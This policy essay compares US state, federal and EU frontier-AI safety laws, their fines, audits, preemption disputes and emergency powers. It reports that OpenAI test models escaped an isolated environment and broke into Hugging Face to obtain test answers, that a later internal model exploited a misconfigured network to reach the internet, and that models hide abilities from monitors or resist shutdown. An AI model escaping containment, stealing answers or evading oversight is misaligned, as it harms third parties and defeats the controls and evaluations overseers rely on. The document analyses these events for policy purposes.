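The act also has no whistleblower protections, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind. The bill had passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, MeriTalk reported. Latham & Watkins describes the law as closely modelled on the California and New York acts. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) points out that it goes a significant step further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

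California has taken a softer approach to outside checks in two laws that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. Under GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state has until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These groups can take payment from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result, and the state must set procedures for suspending those that fall short. But no developer has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme "voluntary". A developer's main legal reason to take part is that a court can consider the audit if someone sues over harm from the model.

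The companion law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that date, only registered auditors can sell the audits it covers. Auditors must not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have made them wait until 12 months after finishing, which would have better protected against auditors going easy on a future employer. The register may open a year after labs need their first auditors in Illinois.

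### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is in this group. Developers have to test these models, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU also covers harms that the American state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation.

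The Code of Practice explains how a company can show that it meets these duties. Independent experts wrote it between autumn 2024 and July 2025. About a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups could comment on drafts. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which gave them more access than most participants but not the final say.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro reported. Meta still has to obey the act and must find another way to show that it does.

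The labs' duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, the Commission says, its AI Office received information from developers and held technical meetings with them about their risk assessments. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents and access to models, require corrective measures, and fine a company €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. An official told Tech Policy Press that the office still wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

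### How much the fines would hurt

SB 53's largest penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI has said its revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. At $20 billion a year, the company would take in enough to cover the fine in about 26 minutes ($1 million ÷ $20 billion × 365 × 24 × 60). A developer just reaching the law's $500 million revenue threshold would need about 17.5 hours.

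| Law | Takes effect | Outside audit | Largest fine | Time to earn it at $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Optional | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Optional | $3 million for a repeat violation | 79 minutes |
| Illinois | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Every year | $3 million for a repeat violation | 79 minutes |
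| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Not in the act itself | 3 per cent of turnover, here $600 million | 11 days |

A lab that broke several commitments could owe several fines, and a public lawsuit might worry its investors and customers more than the fines. But a lab that could gain weeks of sales by skipping a safety test could treat a $1 million fine as a minor expense. The European fine is large enough to matter in that decision.

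### What the laws have produced so far

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high". The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards against deception and sabotage at that level, and thought OpenAI had released the model without them.

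OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested the model couldn't do. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and has apparently not announced a case since. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for breaking a framework. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised. SB 53 allows labs to respond to a dispute like this by writing clearer commitments, or by writing vaguer ones that nobody can accuse them of breaking.

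The best evidence on what labs do with their frameworks comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compared successive versions of them. For eight revisions, the developer had published some explanation of its changes. Zhu found 392 material changes in these revisions and checked whether someone who read only the explanation would learn about each one. The explanations clearly identified 36 per cent of the changes, gave only the general subject of another 34 per cent, and omitted the remaining 30 per cent.

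For example, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds covered AI that substantially sped up research, such as by doubling its 2020–2024 pace. The new version compared the speed-up only with "historical rates", which is much harder to test. In its announcement, the company described its capability levels as "sharpened".

Zhu also examined whether changes strengthened or weakened commitments, this time in twelve revisions, including four that xAI had not explained. About three-quarters of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them somewhere less binding. Where developers had published explanations, these failed to clearly identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened them.

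These figures don't prove that the frameworks became weaker overall, because they leave out 173 new commitments. With those included, developers added or strengthened about as many commitments as they weakened. AI models also did much of the classification, and Zhu was the only human who checked it. The models often disagreed about whether an explanation was clear or only partial, so the finding that developers never mentioned 30 per cent of changes is more reliable than the finding that they failed to identify 64 per cent clearly.

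SB 53 requires labs to justify changes, but their explanations haven't visibly improved. Labs did not clearly identify 60 per cent of changes in revisions before 2026 and 67 per cent afterwards. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly, from 78 to 72 per cent, so there is also no sign that the law made labs weaken their commitments faster. Eight revisions are too few to settle either question.

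Zhu's proposed remedy would take developers little work. They would have to list every material change and say whether it tightens or loosens their commitments. A marked-up copy of the document shows all the changes, and Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions, though not for its largest, which loosened several commitments. The European Code requires a changelog but lets companies describe changes in general terms. It also requires them to send the AI Office each new version within five business days, so officials could make Zhu's comparison themselves.

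Independent checks on whether labs follow their frameworks are scarcer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments were limited, partly because the frameworks were new and no standardised audits existed. The public doesn't yet know how many incidents labs have reported to California, because the state's first summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027. That summary will give only anonymous totals.

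### The case that disclosure leads to more

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a blueprint for measures that generate evidence for later decisions. If several labs reported that models had evaded monitoring, legislators could write a rule about monitoring. Without the reports, legislators would have to rely on leaks and the labs' own announcements.

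Even a weak law needs someone to administer it. The labs will fund New York's new office, which must recommend improvements to the act every year from 2028. By February 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building an AI oversight unit with its own technical expertise, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. His office was also investigating xAI over sexualised images of real people, so SB 53 was not its only reason to hire experts.

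The order in which states acted fits this theory fairly well. California removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, but Illinois included one the following year. In May 2026 Andrew Gounardes, the New York senator who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a bill that would have the new office set minimum standards for labs' frameworks (LegiList's *S 10456* (2026)). The bill would restore some of what New York gave up in the rewrite, but it was still in committee when LegiList recorded it.

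Disclosure laws may not be what led to stronger rules, however. Between SB 53 and the Illinois law, Anthropic restricted the release of a model that could find thousands of software flaws, and even the Trump administration briefly considered a mandatory review. Legislators might have wanted audits after that even without California's law.

### The case that disclosure blocks more

Critics can point to New York, where California's SB 53 helped to weaken a stronger bill. Because California had already passed a lighter law, Governor Hochul could present matching it as sensible coordination. CSIS also found that the strictest bills failed across the states it studied, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. None of the newer state bills kept SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

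A law that copies what companies already do also gives them an easy way to look responsible. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project says SB 53 requires a lab to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it, but lets the lab change the plan. Politicians who pass such a law can claim to have dealt with catastrophic risk, and they have less reason to fight the industry again.

Data-breach laws support a little of each theory. In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their data. By 2018 every state had such a law, and many had gone on to require reasonable security. Congress never passed a general federal law on breach disclosure or data security.

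European legislators avoided some of this uncertainty by deciding on the stronger step in advance. In 2024, before the Code existed, they set a date in the AI Act for the AI Office to gain its enforcement powers, so moving from dialogue to fines did not require a second political fight. SB 53 requires yearly recommendations on which models and companies it should cover, but nothing in it makes the duties themselves stricter. Legislators can still postpone such dates, though. The EU has delayed its separate rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

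### The fight over preemption

If disclosure laws block stronger rules, it will most likely be through a federal law that copies their light duties and forbids states to add more. Congress could instead make those duties a minimum that states can exceed, as it does with the federal minimum wage.

Trump has tried to get rid of state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on such laws. On December 11 of that year Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined ways to restrict federal funding to states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so he needed the courts or Congress to do it. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch federal law that would override existing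 and future state laws.

The order didn't stop New York from finishing its rewrite or Illinois from passing its audit requirement. Hochul agreed to weaken the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, but she gave the bill's vagueness as her reason.

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but let them regulate how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version, but the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

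The draft partly supports both theories. It took its main definitions from the state laws, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the definition of catastrophic risk. Its fines could reach $1 million a day, while the states cap theirs at $1 million or $3 million per violation. The states had given Congress a model to copy and improve, but the draft would have stopped the states from improving it further. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said it would turn the floor on state AI legislation "into a federal ceiling".

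Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to drop the restrictions on states. Her November revision of the FRONTIER Act would keep stronger state laws, as would the SAFE AI Act. Within six months, Trahan, a leading sponsor, had moved from proposing to freeze state laws to proposing to protect them, though it is unclear how much the campaign influenced her.

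There is a good case for one national rule. Labs sell the same model across the country, so a strict law in California affects people in Texas who had no vote on it. Federal agencies have classified information about hacking and weapons that state offices lack. A lab facing fifty regulators may spend money on lawyers instead of safety. Only Congress could create a nationwide regulator with the power to inspect labs and order repairs.

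For frontier models, however, the burden of differing state laws is easy to exaggerate. Levi and colleagues call the three state laws part of an "emerging patchwork", whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a "de facto national compliance standard". The second description is more accurate for now, because a lab can satisfy most of the differing requirements by reporting every incident within 72 hours and hiring one auditor. The patchwork argument is stronger for the hundreds of other state bills on subjects from hiring to chatbots.

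In November 2026 David Rubenstein argued for state action in Just Security. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has also defended the states' role, warning against giving Congress exclusive authority because it had been deadlocked on data protection and AI. States can also try different rules. The audits in Illinois, for example, will show whether auditors can do the job before Congress requires audits nationwide.

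State laws also give supporters of federal regulation something to trade. The White House and many companies want federal law to preempt state laws, and they would have less reason to accept a strong federal law if there were no state laws to preempt. California and New York have already prepared for a federal system and can accept federal incident reports in place of their own if the federal rules are at least as strict, although New York would still want copies.

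Such a trade could improve safety if Congress replaced the state laws with inspections and corrective orders, but it would be a bad one if Congress took away the states' powers and kept only the duty to disclose. Limiting a freeze to three years would reduce the damage. But if the freeze began in 2027 and the Illinois audits exposed a serious gap in 2028, the states would still have to wait until 2030 to close it, unless they persuaded Congress to act sooner.

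## Whether a regime can be ready in time

A three-year freeze on state AI laws that began in 2027 would run past March 2028, the date by which OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher. In September 2026, the company said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saw growing dangers in the acceleration of AI research. Pachocki hoped that AI companies would slow down voluntarily, and he called for mandatory safety rules.

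### Is AI speeding up its own development?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published evidence on this in autumn 2026, but they measured different things.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines research tasks that OpenAI staff gave the company's agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that the agents completed 46 per cent of these tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

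These figures don't show how much faster OpenAI's research is going. A researcher whose agent finishes half of the short jobs may still spend most of the week waiting for a training run or deciding what to try next. The success rate also depends on which tasks people hand over. If staff give the agents harder work as they come to trust them, the figures will understate how much the agents have improved.

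In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its models' improvement. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in late November one of the lab's leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains.

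Both statements could be true. The newest models may have improved faster than the October data showed. Progress may also be getting harder, with AI's help keeping the rate steady.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. On November 10, Anthropic told investors in its amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A company selling shares can be sued for leaving out a serious risk, so Anthropic's lawyers had some reason to declare the threshold met early. But METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the company wasn't just being cautious.

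Lawmakers can act before settling this disagreement, because even Google DeepMind's steady rate is much faster than the rate at which governments write laws.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. It had loosened their usual safeguards for the test. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

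On July 16, the public learned of the attack from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. The company had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so a government review tied to release dates would not have covered it.

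Congress responded quickly at first:

- On July 23 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill requiring labs to be able to shut their models down, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day.
- On August 24 Kelley reported that Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and have a committee vote on it in September.
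- On September 10 Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. By the next day they were disagreeing over how far it should go.
- On September 15 senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
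- By September 29 the Senate talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, found it unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.
- In early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, none of these bills had become law. Trahan had revised hers, and other members had published a new draft.

The July bills came so soon after the break-in because legislators had already written most of the text. The draft of Lieu's bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, and *Congress moves at tech pace* calls even those seven weeks fast for Congress. An incident can draw attention to an existing bill, but legislators who start writing after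 the incident will probably miss the period when their colleagues are most willing to act.

Lieu's bill is also a poor fit for the July break-in. It lets officials intervene after certain incidents but excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the whole attack was part of a test, and the government could reply that the test ended when the models reached another company's servers.

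Five months is a short time for a legislature to consider a new kind of accident in which nobody died, and a law written in a week might have been a bad one. Even without a law, OpenAI shut down the prototype and accepted stricter controls that slowed its research. But those controls were not enough. According to Lorica, another internal model exploited a badly configured network in September to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. He considers rules on securing the training environment the least controversial of the proposals for frontier labs.

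### From a bill to a working regulator

European legislators wanted to regulate AI, but it still took them more than five years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, negotiators "scrambled", as CSIS puts it, to add rules for generative models. The act entered into force in August 2024, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. The early start helped because negotiators could add those rules to an existing bill instead of starting a new one in 2023.

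An American law would also need time to take effect. Suppose Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act on July 1, 2027, and officials met every deadline in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Officials set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing evaluators | Late December 2027 |
| Large labs publish their frameworks and hire auditors | July 2028 |
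| The largest labs hire licensed evaluators, if officials licensed the first one as soon as the rules were ready | Late December 2028 |
| Evaluators deliver their first regular reports | June 2029 |

OpenAI's automated researcher would be due more than a year before the first regular report. The bill sets no waiting period for emergency orders, so the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model from the first day. But for the first year or more, the Secretary would have to judge the danger mostly from what labs, CAISI and the press reported. Congress could shorten this period by funding CAISI to evaluate models while private evaluators apply for licences.

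### Money, staff and conflicts of interest

In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor. That would pay for about 40 specialists at a full cost of $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing power. UK AISI reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission started the EU AI Office with about €46.5 million and lists more than 125 staff, some of whom promote AI in Europe rather than supervise labs.

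OpenAI has revenue of $20 billion a year, so it takes in CAISI's $10 million in less than four and a half hours and UK AISI's yearly budget in about a day and a half. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would cover the AI use of about 17 researchers over 250 working days.

Regulators need much less money than labs because they don't have to build the models. But they need some of the same people, and Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough of them. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and UK AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, each enough to fund CAISI for ten years, though Meta said such offers went only to a few senior people.

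Pay is only part of the hiring problem. An American official who tests models for military uses needs a security clearance, which often takes more than six months to get. Someone leaving a lab may also have to give up shares they have not fully earned yet. A researcher who wants to work on the newest models will see them sooner at a lab, unless the law gives inspectors access to unreleased ones.

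US criminal law forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, so a recruit from a lab usually has to sell their shares in it or stay out of decisions about it. Congress has made selling easier by letting officials postpone the tax on the sale. Staying out of decisions works poorly for an AI regulator because there are so few frontier labs. An expert who can't work on one of five labs misses a fifth of the job, often the part they know best. Even after selling their shares, a former employee may be loyal to the lab, hold a grudge against it, or know its methods so well that they underestimate a rival's.

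A move from the regulator to a lab can create a conflict of interest before it happens, since an official who hopes for a job at a lab may avoid annoying it. Senior American officials can't lobby their old agency for a year after leaving, but they can immediately join a company it regulates and advise it privately. Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, took advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025, and the British appointments watchdog told him not to lobby for them. A longer ban would protect the regulator better but would put off applicants who already face a large pay cut. Congress could offset this by paying former inspectors during the ban, which would cost little because there would be so few of them.

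### Triggers based on capability

Jim VandeHei of Axios wants a governing body that can review models, shut down dangerous ones and "move as fast as the technology". Officials could move faster if Congress decided some questions before the danger arrived. For example, it could pass one of Winter and Bullock's if-then rules, whose powers take effect only when AI reaches a specified capability.

Suppose Congress had passed such a law in March 2026, letting officials station inspectors in any lab whose agents could complete half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. In October OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46 per cent, just below the trigger. OpenAI chose the tasks and counted the successes, so it could have stayed below 50 per cent by giving its agents harder work, perhaps without meaning to. In the same month, Google DeepMind might have met a trigger based on how much code AI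 writes, but it would not have met one based on the pace of progress.

Someone also has to decide whether a lab has reached the threshold. Anthropic made that decision itself in November, under a policy it can rewrite. Trump's executive order gives a similar decision to the NSA's director, who is independent of the labs but could act on weak evidence against a company the president disliked. Alternatively, an evaluator could take the measurements and publish its reasons, an official could make the final decision, and the lab could challenge that decision in court. This would take longer, but it would be harder for a lab to hide a result or for an official to invent one.

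The threshold should depend on what happens when a lab reaches it. If officials inspect a harmless lab by mistake, they waste some time and money, so Congress could set a low threshold for inspections and let any one of several measures trigger them. Stopping a model requires stronger evidence because a mistake would do far more harm. Congress could also copy Anthropic's policy and count expected speed-ups as well as observed ones. Officials could then act earlier, though they would have to defend a forecast in court.

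### Leaving the details to an agency

Congress can write the goal into law and let an agency write the technical rules and decide which companies and models those rules cover. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have to update its definitions of covered companies and models every year. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary would have to review the bill's thresholds every two years and could only raise them.

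Even an agency can't change a rule quickly, because it normally has to publish a draft, consider comments and defend the result against lawsuits. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so a judge can now replace an agency's definition of a phrase such as "loss of control" with their own. Congress can reduce that risk by explicitly giving the agency the power to define the phrase.

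The agency may also never finish the rule, as happened with the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for quarterly reports. Companies that want no rule can cause this by lobbying for delay, and a president who controls the agency can also keep it from finishing.

In 1984 Congress ordered a reluctant Environmental Protection Agency to write rules for burying hazardous waste, and made burial illegal if the agency missed its deadlines. This gave the companies that produced the waste a reason to want the rules on time. An AI law could similarly impose a strict standard for internal deployment that applies until officials replace it with a better one.

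### Powers that expire

Legislators who fear a permanent mistake can give a law an end date. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The House draft of June 2026 limited its moratorium to three years.

If a law has an end date, Congress must decide whether its powers are still necessary, and they lapse if it does nothing. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew a programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists, though few of its members had argued that the danger was over, and federal inspectors lost their authority to enter the plants. An AI law could lapse in the same way during a budget fight, and a lab that expected this might delay an expensive safety measure until the date had passed.

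Renewal can also become automatic. Presidents have extended the national emergency over Iran, which began in 1979, every year for more than four decades. If officials only had to sign a form to extend a limit on training, they might keep it long after the reason for it had gone.

Congress should put end dates on the measures that would do the most harm if it forgot about them. An end date makes sense for a freeze on state laws or a pause in training, because someone then has to justify continuing it. It makes less sense for the power to inspect labs, because losing that power would leave Congress with less evidence for its other decisions.

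### Emergency orders

The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would both let a cabinet secretary stop a model quickly, but they handle the risks of that power differently:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| What triggers an order | An incident that has happened | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| When a lab can challenge the evidence in court | Immediately | After a final order, up to 45 days later |
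| When the order ends | No set date | After 45 days at most; a final order lasts 90 days and is renewable |
| Largest fine for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

Under the Kill Switch Act, a lab has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The order stays in force during the appeal, which is reasonable for a model that might be dangerous but makes a mistaken order expensive.

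The Kill Switch Act's definition of an incident includes a model that hides an ability from its monitors or resists an instruction to shut down, so officials who wait for an incident could still act before anyone suffered harm that nobody can undo. But the definition is open to abuse because it also covers a model that pursues a goal its developer did not intend, including by ignoring instructions in a high-stakes setting. Today's models do that often enough that a hostile Secretary could find a recent example at almost any lab. The Secretary's order would have to be "proportionate", and a judge might strike it down, but the lab could lose weeks of business first.

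The FRONTIER Act protects labs better on this point. Each order must state what would end it, and the Secretary can't issue a second provisional order for the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed. But the Act does little about a Secretary who fails to act. Congress could require the Secretary to explain in writing any refusal to act on an evaluator's warning, so that Congress and other officials could object in time.

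If Congress passed both bills as they stand, they might also interfere with each other. The FRONTIER Act prevents officials from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk unless that law refers to the act by section, which the Kill Switch Act doesn't. A lab could therefore ask a court to declare a shutdown order from Homeland Security unenforceable, and the two departments might argue about their powers during the emergency.

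### Practising with the labs

Officials and labs could rehearse for an emergency. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gathered about 50 AI experts from government and industry to talk through an imagined security incident. After a second exercise that September, it published a guide to sharing information during a real incident. CISA would also write the rules under the Kill Switch Act, so it would be a natural organiser of future rehearsals.

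The Hugging Face break-in would make a good scenario for an exercise. A company finds an AI agent in its systems and doesn't know who is running it. Players would have to work out whom the company should call, how quickly a lab could recognise its own model, and whether the attack still counted as a test. They would also have to agree on which secretary could order a shutdown. A disagreement about that would take up only an afternoon in an exercise, and Congress could fix the law afterwards.

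Exercises need no new law, but they fail if the players choose an easy scenario or if nobody fixes the problems that come up. A lab could also use an exercise to learn what evidence officials look for, or to win the sympathy of the people who may later have to shut down its model. CISA could reduce these risks by writing the scenario without the labs' help, inviting outside evaluators to watch, and reporting to Congress six months later on which problems each side had fixed.
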